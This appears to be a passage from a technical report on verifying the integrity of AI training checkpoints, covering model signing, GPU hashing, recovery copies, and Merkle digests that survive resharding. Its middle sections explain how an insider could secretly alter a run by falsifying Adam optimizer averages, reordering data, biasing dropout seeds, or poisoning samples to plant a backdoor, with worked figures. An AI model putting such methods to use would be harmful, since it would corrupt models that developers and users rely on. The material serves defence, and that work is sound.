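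OpenSSF (2025) has since published a specification for the signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. OMS puts the manifest in an in-toto statement and keeps the signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format.

The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classifies the library as alpha software. This version can hash files and parts of files, but not individual tensors, so its digests depend on how the job divides the state into files. It supports ordinary private keys, certificates, keys held in hardware devices and Sigstore's short-lived certificates. Automated signing with a Sigstore identity works on four platforms, including GitHub Actions and Google Cloud, so a developer with its own cluster may need to manage keys itself.

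A short-lived certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, so a job that signs every checkpoint this way has to request a new certificate at each save. A failed request could leave a checkpoint unsigned. Sigstore also records each signature in its transparency log, but a developer who wants to hide the timing of its checkpoints can use a private Sigstore service.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for model signing. The lowest is a signature on the model as an opaque file, and signing each checkpoint achieves only this level. The next adds verifiable links between the model and the artifacts it depends on, and the highest adds structured information about how the developer produced the model. A chain of segment records needs both the links and the structured information. According to CoSAI, the library is meant to support signed provenance in future releases.

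Companies already sign finished models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *signature verification* instructions show users how to check the signatures on its Granite models. These signatures protect the files users download, but not the checkpoints from which training resumed.

### Hashing on the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves both hashing and signing to the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi argue that insider attacks make it worthwhile to verify a model before every use, and cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. Sentry hashes a checkpoint's values before they leave GPU memory, and hashes a model's values after they are loaded there. Tampering on the host, in storage or in transit can then be detected, provided the machines that run Sentry are trustworthy.

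An ordinary hash function processes a file from beginning to end, so it cannot make good use of a GPU's thousands of small processors. Sentry divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes many blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, and copying them into one region would need as much extra memory as the model itself. Sentry's best method reads the layers where they are and needs only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 GB.

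On a CPU, GPT2-XL took 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function, or about 0.33 GB per second in the slowest case. On an RTX A6000 GPU, Sentry was up to 269 times faster with the SHA-3 hash function. If the 26 seconds also refer to SHA-3, the GPU needed about 0.1 seconds and processed nearly 90 GB per second. With the more common SHA-256, the same GPU was up to 30 times faster than a CPU, a smaller gain because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. Signing a single digest took 9 milliseconds. Four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical digests, which matters if a job resumes on other hardware.

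Sentry would need several changes before a platform could use it for segment records:

- Gan and Ghodsi tested models that fit on one GPU. A large run would have to combine digests from thousands of GPUs, and the result would depend on the parallelism layout.
- Their method hashes the model's weights. A resumable checkpoint also needs digests for the optimizer values, the data position and the rest of the training state.
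- Sentry copies the private signing key into GPU memory, where the training code also runs. SLSA Level 3 requires the platform to keep the key away from the job. Since signing takes so little time, the platform could send the digest to a separate signing service instead.
- A Merkle root differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data. The segment record has to name the method, or a verifier who hashes the stored file will find a mismatch even if nobody has changed it.

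The Intel paper proposes similar software for Intel GPUs. It claims that verification takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require a rate above 1 TB per second. That is about the GPU memory bandwidth the paper gives, so Sentry's measurements are a safer basis for planning. The Intel proposal's hardware attestation also depends on TDX Connect, an Intel feature that extends a processor's protected area to the GPU. The paper describes this feature as upcoming.

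### What hashing costs

This estimate of the overhead assumes a model with one trillion parameters. Its checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, 12 for the main weights and the two Adam averages and 2 for a 16-bit working copy, or 14 TB in total. Beam's full checkpoints are slightly larger, at about 15 bytes per parameter. The estimate also assumes that the job divides the state evenly among 1,000 hosts with eight GPUs each, and that one machine can hash 1 GB per second. The assumed rates were not measured on a real cluster.

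| Who hashes the 14 TB | Assumed rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1 GB/s | 3.9 hours |
| A separate service with 20 machines | 1 GB/s each | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 hosts, at the slowest CPU rate from Gan and Ghodsi | 0.33 GB/s each | 42 seconds |
| 1,000 hosts | 1 GB/s each | 14 seconds |
| 8,000 GPUs, at the fastest rate estimated for Sentry | 89 GB/s each | 0.02 seconds |

Combining 1,000 digests and signing the result takes very little time in comparison. If training waits 14 seconds for the hosts to hash a checkpoint, the delay uses up 31 GPU-hours. With 10-second steps, that slows training by 0.14% if there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 1.4% if there is one every 100. Hashing in the background avoids the wait but again leaves time between copying and hashing when the checkpoint could be altered.

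The delay that led Google to leave checkpoint signing off by default is therefore serious for a tool that runs on one machine, but small for a cluster that hashes in parallel. Verification at a restart would take another 14 seconds, which is negligible for a job that restarts every few hours. An independent digest from the control plane would take longer, because a separate service has to read all 14 TB back from storage. With 20 machines, this would take about 12 minutes, so it would finish before the next checkpoint even if the job saves every 100 steps (about every 17 minutes).

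### Copies in other machines' memory

Some recoveries bypass storage entirely. An influential early example is Gemini, a research system that Wang, Jia and colleagues presented at the SOSP conference in 2023 (unrelated to Google's models of the same name). Each machine keeps a recent copy of its training state in host memory and sends another copy to a peer. If a machine fails, its replacement gets the state from the surviving peer. Copying to memory is fast enough to do at every step. The job still saves to remote storage, but less often, in case a failure destroys all the copies of some part of the state. Google Cloud and Amazon now offer tiered checkpointing services that likewise combine copies in the cluster's memory with less frequent saves to object storage.

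Suppose the peers in the example run hold a complete copy of the state from step 3,200 when segment A crashes. Segment B can resume from there instead of from step 3,000, which saves 33 minutes of training. But the last output in segment A's record is the step 3,000 checkpoint. Segment B would start from a state that was never saved to a file or signed, so a verifier who follows the chain policy would have to reject the segment. Relaxing the policy to allow such recoveries would also let an insider start a segment from an arbitrary state and describe it as a copy from memory.

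An administrator of the peer machine can alter the recovery copy in its memory. So can anyone who can misuse the network hardware, because many clusters let one machine write directly into another's memory for speed. A compromised machine can also damage the model during training by sending false updates, but the job averages those updates with others, and the optimizer limits how far each one moves the weights. Altering a recovery copy lets the attacker set the weights directly, and the job soon overwrites the evidence.

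The optimizer values are the easiest target because a replacement machine may have no second copy of its optimizer slice to check against, whereas it could compare the weights it receives with those of another group of GPUs.

To protect the copy, the original machine can hash its state before sending it and report the digest to the control plane. Sending the digest only to the peer would not help, since the peer could change both the copy and the digest. The replacement machine then hashes what it receives and checks the result against the control plane's digest. All the machines must recover the same step, because some may have finished a copy that others had only started. The control plane only needs to keep digests for the most recent complete copies. After a crash, it can update segment A's record to include the step the job recovered, listed as an output that existed only in memory.

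For 1,000 hosts, this means sending about 32 KB of digests per step. Hashing is harder. At 1 GB per second, each host would need 14 seconds to hash its 14 GB, longer than a 10-second step. The hosts would have to use many processor cores at once, hash on the GPU, or copy less often. An extra 14 seconds matters much less during a recovery.

The state is lost once the machines overwrite their memory, even if a digest of it remains. To repeat segment B, an auditor would have to start from the step 3,000 checkpoint and first repeat the last 200 steps of segment A. If training is bit-exact, the auditor could then use the digest to check whether they had reached the state from which segment B started.

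## Tampering with the optimizer, the data order and other saved state

An auditor who compares only digests of the weights cannot prove that two training states are the same. Two jobs that start from identical weights can produce different models, because the next update also depends on the optimizer values, the learning rate, the random numbers and the next batch. In 32-bit precision, Adam's two averages make up two thirds of the saved values, and a digest of the weights would not detect changes to them.

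### A false average in Adam

For a weight w, let m be Adam's average of recent gradients and v its average of their squares. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, gives the full formula. Without its small corrections, a step with gradient g and learning rate η works like this:

```
m  becomes  0.9 m + 0.1 g
w  becomes  w − η m / √v
```

Suppose an attacker adds a false amount d to the saved m of the step 5,000 checkpoint and leaves w alone. After the first step of segment C, 0.9 d of the false amount remains in m, so the weight moves by an extra η × 0.9 d/√v. The second step adds η × 0.81 d/√v, and so on. If v and η stay roughly constant, the total is:

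```
η × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) × d/√v  =  9 × η × d/√v
```

The weight moves in the opposite direction to d. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a false amount 100 times as large as √v shifts the weight by 0.09, which is large for a language model, where a typical weight might be around 0.02. Many teams limit the size of gradients, but they do so before a gradient enters the average, so the limit doesn't affect a false average already in the checkpoint.

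About 99% of the shift happens within 44 steps, or 15 minutes on segment C's 32 GPUs. When the job saves its next checkpoint at step 6,000, almost nothing of d remains in m, but the weight has moved. Later gradients may push the weight partly back. The optimizer values in C's checkpoints look normal, so the altered input file is the only direct evidence, if anyone kept it.

Changes to v can last much longer. With a decay rate of 0.999, an old value's contribution to v takes 693 steps to halve. If an attacker multiplies the saved v of a weight by a million, that weight initially changes at a thousandth of its normal speed, and at step 10,000 it still changes at about 1/82 of that speed. This could keep later training from removing something the attacker wants to preserve. Many teams use a decay rate of 0.95 for language models, which shortens the effect to about 270 steps.

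### Optimizer values that are slightly wrong

Small errors in these values are often harmless. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) describes a checkpoint in which the weights and v are from step 1,000 but m is from step 999. The job loads it without an error, and the paper warns of divergence or a worse final model many steps later. The formula above suggests a much smaller effect in this case. An m that is one step old differs from the correct m by a tenth of the difference between m and the latest gradient. Multiplying that by nine gives a shift in each weight of roughly one ordinary update.

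Some checkpointing methods accept such errors deliberately. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves different layers at different steps and limits how old each one may be. The paper proves that a v from up to S steps ago differs from the current one by at most 2(1 − β₂^S)G², where β₂ is the decay rate of v and G is the largest possible gradient. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) compresses both averages with small, bounded errors. After 100 further updates, losses on held-out data were still close to those of an exact copy.

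These results apply to honest values, but an attacker's d has no such limit. A team used to small errors in restored states may also overlook a deliberate one. The platform should therefore compute the digest from the values that the next segment will load, after any compression.

### The learning rate and other settings

The schedule usually calculates the learning rate from a step counter in the checkpoint. Suppose the rate in the example run falls in a straight line from its peak at step 0 to zero at step 10,000. If someone resets the counter to zero at step 5,000, segment C starts at the peak and ends at half of it, so its average learning rate is three times the planned average. Nothing corrects the counter later, so the error lasts until the end of the run. The loss might look worse than expected, but a plot of the learning rate would show the problem immediately.

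Saved settings can also override the signed configuration. When a PyTorch job loads a saved optimizer, it normally restores the learning rate, decay rates and weight decay from the checkpoint too. So C's record could contain the correct configuration even though the job used different values.

*When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) proves that an interruption does no harm if the job restores its weights, momentum, normalization statistics and effective step count. The sequence of updates is then the same as in an uninterrupted run, except for the order of the batches, because the data loader restarts in each session. The paper treats the change in order as ordinary randomness, which is reasonable unless someone chooses the order.

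### Position in the data

Data loaders read ahead, which can make a resumed job skip data by accident. If the loader has read 20 batches that the model has not yet trained on, and the checkpoint stores the loader's position, the resumed job skips those 20 batches. *Check-N-Run* (2020), a checkpointing system for recommendation models, avoids this by setting exactly how many batches the loader reads before each save. *Zephon* instead replays the unfinished data after a restart and drops every record up to a saved cursor. Changing that cursor would make the job skip or repeat data.

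The saved state can also contain training data. In *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), the data loader's state includes buffers of already prepared tokens. With four worker processes, this state totaled about 1 GB. An attacker could change the text in these buffers without touching the dataset, so the dataset's digest would still match. The job would train on the altered text once and then discard it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 20 poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but the same number at the end did not. Attacks were most successful when the examples were spread evenly, and continued training on clean data eventually reduced their success to almost zero.

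### Attacks that only change the order

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed that an attacker can harm a model without altering any data. Their attacker controls only how examples reach the training job. During the first pass through the data, the attacker trains a small second model on the same batches. The attacker then uses this model to estimate each example's loss and chooses an order based on the estimates.

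The order of the data matters because each update changes the weights at which the job calculates the next gradient. Over one pass, the largest part of the total change is the learning rate times the sum of all gradients at the starting weights, which is the same in any order. The order affects a smaller term that grows with the square of the learning rate, so reordering attacks need a high enough learning rate.

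Shumailov and colleagues tested two image datasets and one collection of news articles. The table shows the results for sorting from low to high loss, measured when each model performed best on its test data.

| Order of the data | CIFAR-10, training / test accuracy | CIFAR-100, training / test accuracy | AGNews, training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.5% / 90.5% | 100.0% / 75.6% | 93.1% / 90.9% |
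| Whole batches sorted | 99.6% / 79.1% | 100.0% / 54.0% | 94.0% / 90.4% |
| Individual examples sorted | 20.2% / 30.1% | 96.1% / 20.5% | 98.9% / 59.3% |

Sorting whole batches hardly affected the news classifier but clearly damaged both image classifiers. Their training accuracy was at least as high as normal, so someone who watched only the training curve would have missed the attack. Sorting individual examples did more damage because it also changed which examples shared a batch. In another test, performance was still 3% lower at epoch 100 after a single sorted pass at epoch 10.

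The attackers could also plant a backdoor by selecting ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. With access to the model, they made it respond to a flag-like pattern in 91% of cases (standard deviation 13 points). Without access, the best result was 68% (standard deviation 19 points). Ordinary poisoning of the images achieved over 99%. The selection attack repeats some images and omits others, so a check that each image appears exactly once per pass could expose it, but that check would not detect sorting.

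*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) proves that adversarial shuffling slows convergence for a class of optimization problems, which supports the finding that a malicious data order slows training. But the 2021 experiments used small classifiers and many passes through the data, so they are weak evidence about a large language model that sees most of its data once.

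An attacker's control over the data order through a checkpoint depends on how the checkpoint represents that order. Some training frameworks, such as Megatron-LM, keep a shuffled list of examples on disk, and anyone who can edit that list can choose any order. If the loader instead calculates the order from a saved seed, the attacker can only choose among random-looking orders. In both cases, C's record could still list the correct batch numbers, because the list or the seed determines which examples those numbers refer to.

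### Random-number state

Random numbers also determine which parts of a network are switched off during training, a technique called dropout. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, replaced the random choice with a malicious one. This lowered an image classifier's precision for one class from 81.7% to 47.1% without reducing its overall accuracy. A cruder attack, which always dropped the first half of each batch, lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

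Yuan and colleagues changed the dropout code, which gives an attacker much more control than changing a saved random state does. On NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch's saved random state is little more than a seed and a counter. An attacker can try many seeds and keep the most useful one, but cannot choose which individual units to drop. Many large language models also train without dropout.

According to Yuan and colleagues, the attack is hard to prove afterwards because ordinary random dropout could have dropped the same units, and recording every dropped unit is impractical. A recorded seed makes chance a much weaker excuse, since anyone with the same generator can calculate which units the job should have dropped.

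Statistical tests of a random-number generator are a poor substitute for recording its state. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, hid an attack on robustness certification in a generator, and the tests suggested by NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect it. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found frameworks that set seeds from a fixed string or the system time. Their tool, RNGGuard, replaces insecure random functions and can test the numbers during training. But an old random state from the same run would pass any test of quality, because its numbers are as good as when the job first used them.

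### What loss curves miss

After a restart, engineers often check whether the loss continues smoothly. This catches large errors, but several experiments show how much it misses:

- Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated faulty chips while training small language models. In most of their tests of different bits and calculations, the evaluation loss stayed close to normal, yet the weights changed in every run.
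- *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) introduced tiny gradient differences in a single step and then calculated 63 more updates on healthy hardware. Whenever a difference remained, all 1,017 of the model's predictions changed, although some recorded losses were identical.
- Kim rescaled pairs of weight matrices in a checkpoint so that the model's function stayed the same. The loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 points worse.

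A digest of the weights would catch Kim's edit before the restart, but the result still shows that testing a restored model's answers cannot replace comparing its state. *ZOCheck* (2026), a checkpointing method for fine-tuning, compares digests of all parameters after every step. Runs with one and three failures matched an uninterrupted run exactly. This test requires deterministic training and a reference run, and for a large model a developer can afford a reference run only over short stretches.

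### Honest resume faults

Ordinary bugs can have the same effects as tampering. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. The system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models. Five of them changed the state when a job resumed, without causing an error message. These five involved the learning-rate schedule, the data position, the optimizer's step count and an embedding table divided among GPUs.

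In one case, the optimizer of GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count. Adam uses this count to correct its averages early in a run, when they are still close to zero. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a count that restarts at zero would shrink the updates to about 15% of their normal size after ten steps and 80% after 1,000. The loss of the resumed run differed from that of an uninterrupted one by up to 3.7%, compared with at most 0.02% between repeated uninterrupted runs. Wen and colleagues mention that another tool, Megatron-Bridge, accepts a resumed run within 1% of the original. That threshold would catch this bug but allow differences 50 times the measured noise.

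Their own check compares, bit by bit, each process's state after loading with its state right after the save, and it found all five faults first. Combined with the file's digest, it helps separate tampering from bugs. If the digest is wrong, the file changed after the save. If the digest is right but the loaded state differs from the saved state, the loading software is at fault, and the error will probably recur when someone repeats the restart. Neither result proves intent, because an insider can introduce a bug on purpose.

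### When the running process is malicious

All these checks assume that the training process itself has not been compromised. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious add-on for the software layer that runs a model's calculations. It can read and change gradients and weights during training. With the add-on, a backdoor from a single poisoned example worked more than 97% of the time in their image-classification tests.

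A tampered checkpoint enters the run once, and checking a complete digest at the restart can stop it. A malicious process, however, can interfere at every step, before anyone hashes the result, so the altered checkpoint gets a valid record and checking the chain reveals no mismatch. Rahaman and colleagues also note that a signature on a software package confirms which package a team installed, but not what the package does to the model's values. The segment record therefore has to identify every add-on so that investigators can later find the runs that used a bad one.

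### What to hash and what to sign

A digest can protect values that change during training, but the verifier doesn't independently know what most of them should be. The verifier can know which rules and settings to expect, because the developer can fix them before the run starts.

| Part of the run | The checkpoint digest must cover | The signed configuration must fix |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Both averages and the step count | Optimizer type, decay rates, weight decay and gradient limit |
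| Learning rate | Position in the schedule | Peak, shape and length of the schedule |
| Random numbers | State of every generator in every process | Type of generator, first seed and the rule for deriving other seeds |
| Data | Every reader's position, all buffers and any stored order | Dataset digest, shuffling rule and approved skips |
| Software | Nothing, unless the checkpoint contains code | Digests of the training code, libraries and add-ons |

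If a setting has both a signed value and a value in the checkpoint, the job should use the signed value and refuse to start when the two differ. Saving less state also leaves an attacker less to alter. *CropCop* calculates its random image changes from the seed, the epoch and a fixed identifier for each image, so a verifier can recalculate them without any saved random state. To make it harder to try many seeds and keep a favourable one, the developer should log the first seed before training or derive it from the transparency log's root at that time.

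Finally, the job should compare its state after loading with the state when the checkpoint was saved, as Wen and colleagues do. Their process-by-process comparison works directly only if the saving and loading jobs divide the state the same way. Segment C loads a checkpoint from 64 GPUs onto 32, so its processes hold different pieces of the state than segment B's processes saved.

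## Proving that a resharded or converted checkpoint is the same model

Before segment C of the example run starts, the team rewrites the step 5,000 checkpoint for 32 GPUs. The copy, 5,000*, should hold the same training state, but its file digests differ from the original's. A verifier therefore can't tell from the file digests whether the conversion only rearranged values or also changed some of them.

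### How parallelism divides a checkpoint

Large runs split the work among GPUs in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism cuts individual weight matrices into pieces, called shards, and gives each GPU one piece. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different GPUs. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different part of each batch, so a checkpoint needs only one copy of the weights. To save memory, many frameworks also use a technique called ZeRO, which divides the optimizer values, and sometimes the weights, among these groups.

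The largest run reported in *ByteCheckpoint* trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs. It cut matrices into 8 shards, divided the layers into 16 stages and kept 70 copies of the model. Each GPU's process writes one file for weights, one for optimizer values and one for other state, so a checkpoint has 26,880 files, plus the data loader's. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) warns that so many files can overload the servers that keep track of them.

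Changing any of these three numbers can change which values share a file. If the team in the example halves only the number of data-parallel groups, each shard of the weights stays the same, but the slices of the optimizer values change.

Resharding is also routine. In six months, ByteDance's platform resharded checkpoints 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move models between training stages and 19,844 times to evaluate them. A check that needs a person's attention would be impractical at that rate.

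### The same matrix in two files and in four

Consider a 4×4 weight matrix:

```
 1   2   3   4
 5   6   7   8
 9  10  11  12
13  14  15  16
```

Two GPUs can hold two rows each, or four GPUs can hold one row each. This example uses an insecure toy function so that the digests are easy to check by hand. The function starts at 0 and, for each value, multiplies the current result by 10, adds the value and keeps the remainder after division by 97. For the first row, the results are 1, 12, 26 and 70, so the digest is 70.

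| Layout | File | Values | Toy digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shards | 0 | 1–8 | 3 |
| Two shards | 1 | 9–16 | 31 |
| Four shards | 0 | 1–4 | 70 |
| Four shards | 1 | 5–8 | 52 |
| Four shards | 2 | 9–12 | 34 |
| Four shards | 3 | 13–16 | 16 |

All 16 values are unchanged, but no digest from the first layout appears in the second. A signed manifest of the two files can't be used to verify the four files, because it contains only the digests 3 and 31.

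### How current systems reshard

PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) reshards a checkpoint while loading it. Each process saves at least one file. When a job resumes with another layout, PyTorch compares the boundaries of each new shard with those of the saved pieces, so that each process reads only the values it needs. This method never writes a converted checkpoint, so segment C could be recorded with the original step 5,000 checkpoint as its input, and the graph would not need to include a conversion. But the rearranged state exists only in memory, so a verifier has no file of it to hash.

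Megatron Core, the library behind Megatron-LM, has two formats for optimizer values. According to NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*, the default format is fast but does not allow changes in tensor or pipeline parallelism, while the other is slower but allows any change. To bring optimizer values from older versions into a newer format, users run what NVIDIA calls a "dummy training job", which loads the old checkpoint, saves a new one and exits after one iteration. In its instructions, NVIDIA does not say whether that iteration updates the weights. If it does, the new checkpoint is one step ahead of the old one, and recording the job as a conversion would be wrong.

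DeepSpeed's universal format removes the layout from the files. Lian, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Checkpointing*, describe a converter that works in four steps:

1. Read the ordinary checkpoint files and extract the fragments of every parameter.
2. Join the fragments according to how the job divided that parameter.
3. Remove any padding.
4. Save three 32-bit files per parameter, one for the weight and one for each Adam average.

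A new job then cuts these files to fit its own layout. DeepSpeed runs this conversion as a separate step between saving and resuming, and only when the layout changes. Converting a one-trillion-parameter model on 128 machines took 2.9 minutes, or 4.1 minutes including saving and loading. The method helped the BLOOM project in July 2022, when its allocation of 48 machines expired after nearly three months of training and only 24 machines were available to replace them.

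*ByteCheckpoint* keeps the original files and adds an index. For each piece of a tensor, the index lists the tensor's name, the piece's start and length along each dimension, and where its bytes are stored. A new job uses the index to find the pieces that overlap its own shards, and reshards them during loading. Previously, the platform used separate conversion jobs, which took 31 minutes on average when a training run resumed. The table shows resharding times during loading.

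| Model | GPUs before and after | Existing system | *ByteCheckpoint*, weights and optimizer | *ByteCheckpoint*, full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, video | 32 to 64 | 74.9 s (PyTorch) | 16.0 s | Not reported |
| 4 billion parameters, video | 128 to 64 | 91.0 s (PyTorch) | 13.6 s | Not reported |
| 70 billion parameters, text | 2,400 to 4,800 | 126.3 s (Megatron) | 62.1 s | 401.2 s |
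| 70 billion parameters, text | 4,800 to 2,400 | 64.6 s (Megatron) | 54.3 s | 116.0 s |

The full state takes longer mainly because of the data loader. The PyTorch and Megatron versions in this test could not reshard its buffers.

Speed is much better documented than correctness. Lian and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model for 100 steps, resumed it in several other layouts for another 100, and found that the loss curves matched. They also tested older versions of the PyTorch and Megatron systems, which failed on some layout changes. These failures produced errors instead of wrong values, which is safer. *ByteCheckpoint* likewise reports smooth loss curves after resharding, along with unit tests, but it shows exactly equal losses only for a run that resumed in the same layout.

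A smooth loss curve is weak evidence, since Kim's altered checkpoint passed that test. A new layout can also change the order in which GPUs add numbers, so the loss may differ slightly even after a perfect conversion. It is better to compare the values before training continues.

### A digest that does not depend on the layout

The index in *ByteCheckpoint* suggests how to do this. Every piece has a fixed place in a complete tensor, whichever file contains it, so a platform can hash the complete tensors instead of the files. No ready-made standard for such a digest has turned up, but one can build it from familiar parts. With H as an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, the definition could be:

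```
leaf i  =  H("leaf", i, values in block i)
node    =  H("node", left digest, right digest)
tensor  =  H("tensor", name, shape, number type, block shape, top node)
state   =  H("state", all tensor digests, sorted by name)
```

The leaves and nodes form a Merkle tree, as in a transparency log. Each block is a part of the complete tensor whose boundaries stay the same when the layout changes. The words "leaf" and "node" prevent anyone from passing off a pair of digests as a block of weights.

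The other fields prevent different states from having the same digest:

- Without names, someone could swap two matrices of the same shape.
- Without shapes, a 4×4 matrix and a 2×8 matrix could have the same digest.
- Without the number type, the same bits could represent different values. The 16 bits written 3F80 in hexadecimal mean 1.0 in the bfloat16 format and 1.875 in the older float16 format.

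For the 4×4 matrix, let each row be one block. With the toy function and without the extra fields, the tree looks like this:

```
              19
           /      \
         73        65
        /  \      /  \
      70    52  34    16
```

In the two-shard layout, the first host computes the digests 70 and 52 from its rows and combines them into 73. The second host computes 65 in the same way. The control plane combines 73 and 65 into 19. In the four-shard layout, each host sends the digest of its one row, and the control plane does the remaining steps. The top digest is 19 in both cases, and no host needs access to another host's weights.

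Suppose the conversion changes the 7 in the second row to an 8. That row's digest becomes 62 instead of 52, the node above it becomes 83, and the top digest becomes 22. A verifier can find the altered row by comparing the two trees from the top down, without reading the other three rows.

The Merkle tree also lets a host check the part of a file it reads without reading the rest. The host hashes its own blocks and uses a few digests from the tree to check them against the signed state digest. With only a digest of the whole file, a host that needed a tenth of the file would have to read all of it to check that part.

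The file manifest is still necessary because the job has to check files that might contain malicious code before opening them. The segment record should therefore include both the manifest digest and the state digest. The model-signing library described earlier can produce only the manifest digest.

### Choosing the blocks

Neither layout in the example splits a row across GPUs. If four GPUs instead held one column each, none would have a complete row to hash. They would have to exchange values first, or the platform could hash smaller blocks.

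*Simulating Unified Tensor Resharding in heterogeneous AI systems* (2026) gives an example in which 12 values move from six shards to four. Cutting at every boundary of either layout produces eight pieces, with 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2 values. These pieces are useful for moving the data but can't serve as permanent blocks, because a third layout would need different cuts. If the blocks are instead fixed at two values each, every shard in the six-shard layout holds exactly one block, but the four-shard layout splits two of the six blocks between hosts. For each split block, one host has to send one value to its neighbour.

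Storage systems have a similar problem. *Orbax* (2026) describes a checkpointing library for JAX and gives an example in which 64 devices each hold one piece of a matrix. The library can store each piece as four smaller chunks, so that a job with a different layout reads fewer values it does not need. A platform could use the same chunks as Merkle blocks if it fixed their shape for the whole run.

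Smaller blocks fit more layouts but create more digests. For the 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, blocks of 8,192 bytes would need about 1.7 billion leaf digests, which would take up 55 GB, or 0.4% of the checkpoint. With one-megabyte blocks, the digests would take up less than half a gigabyte. Hosts can discard the leaf digests and recompute them when needed, as long as the signed record keeps the state digest.

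Data parallelism creates several copies of each block. In an example from *NCCL M2N* (2026), a 4×8 matrix is resharded from four shards to two, and two GPUs receive identical copies of each new shard. Only one GPU in each pair has to hash its shard, but if both do, the platform can also detect any difference between the copies.

### Signing the conversion or repeating it

A developer could instead treat the conversion as a separate build step. The platform signs a record containing the digests of the original files, the converted files and the conversion program, along with both layouts. This needs no new kind of digest and works for any conversion. However, the record only shows which program ran, so a checkpoint altered by a bug or hidden change in the program still gets a valid record.

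A verifier could also rerun the conversion, which for a trillion-parameter model means obtaining 14 TB of original files and 14 TB of converted ones. Lian and colleagues report that converting on many machines was up to 257 times faster than converting in sequence. If that figure applies to their largest model, its three-minute conversion would take about 12.5 hours in sequence. The verifier also needs the same software version, because PyTorch doesn't guarantee that later versions can read saved state. Even then, the new files may have different digests if the program writes tensors in a different order or adds a timestamp.

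| Method | What the verifier needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare state digests | A digest from before the conversion and one from after it | Does not cover values outside the digest, and exact equality fails after rounding |
| Check a signed conversion record | The record, and trust in the platform and program | A faulty or malicious program gets a valid record |
| Repeat the conversion | Both checkpoints, the program and enough machines | The repetition reproduces any fault in the program |

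Comparing state digests is the strongest test for ordinary resharding, because the hashing program can be independent of the conversion program. It also works after the team deletes the original files, provided the platform computed the first digest when segment B saved the checkpoint. If the platform computes both digests from the converted files, the comparison proves nothing. The signed record is still useful for linking the two checkpoints in the graph and identifying the program if someone later finds a fault in it.

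### Difficult tensors

The method depends on a precise rule for turning files into complete tensors. The signed configuration should fix that rule before the run starts. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose a rule afterwards that makes two different checkpoints look equal.

Padding is the simplest complication. Lian and colleagues describe a tensor with 1,024 values that three processes have to share. ZeRO adds two values so that each process gets 342. If two processes later take over, each should hold 512 values, not 513, so the converter removes the padding first. The state digest should leave it out too, provided the padding never affects the calculation. Some models add unused rows to the table that represents their vocabulary, and if those rows take part in training, the digest should include them.

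Fused tensors are more dangerous because a mistake can preserve every value and still break the model. Language models often store three matrices, called query, key and value, as a single tensor. Suppose each has two rows and two GPUs share them. The first GPU holds q1, k1 and v1, and the second holds q2, k2 and v2. Simply joining the files gives this order:

```
joined files:    q1  k1  v1  q2  k2  v2
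correct tensor:  q1  q2  k1  k2  v1  v2
```

Both tensors have the same shape, so the job could load the wrong one without an error. In many newer models, the query matrix is also larger than the other two, so the converter has to know each size. Hashing each of the three matrices under its own name would expose the mistake.

Some programs store a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. A square matrix keeps its shape, so a shape check would not detect the swap. In the 4×4 example, the first row of the swapped matrix is 1, 5, 9 and 13, and its toy digest is 51 instead of 70. The rule has to specify which tensors to swap back before hashing.

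Shards of flattened optimizer values are hard to describe because they can end in the middle of a row. *ByteCheckpoint* gives the example of a tensor with three rows of two values, split equally between two processes, so that each gets three values, or one and a half rows. The system describes the first shard as two rectangular pieces, a full row and a single value from the next row. Each value's position is then known without reassembling the tensor. In tests, processing the shards this way took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 4 to 6 seconds for PyTorch's method. A platform can use the same positions to assign values to Merkle blocks.

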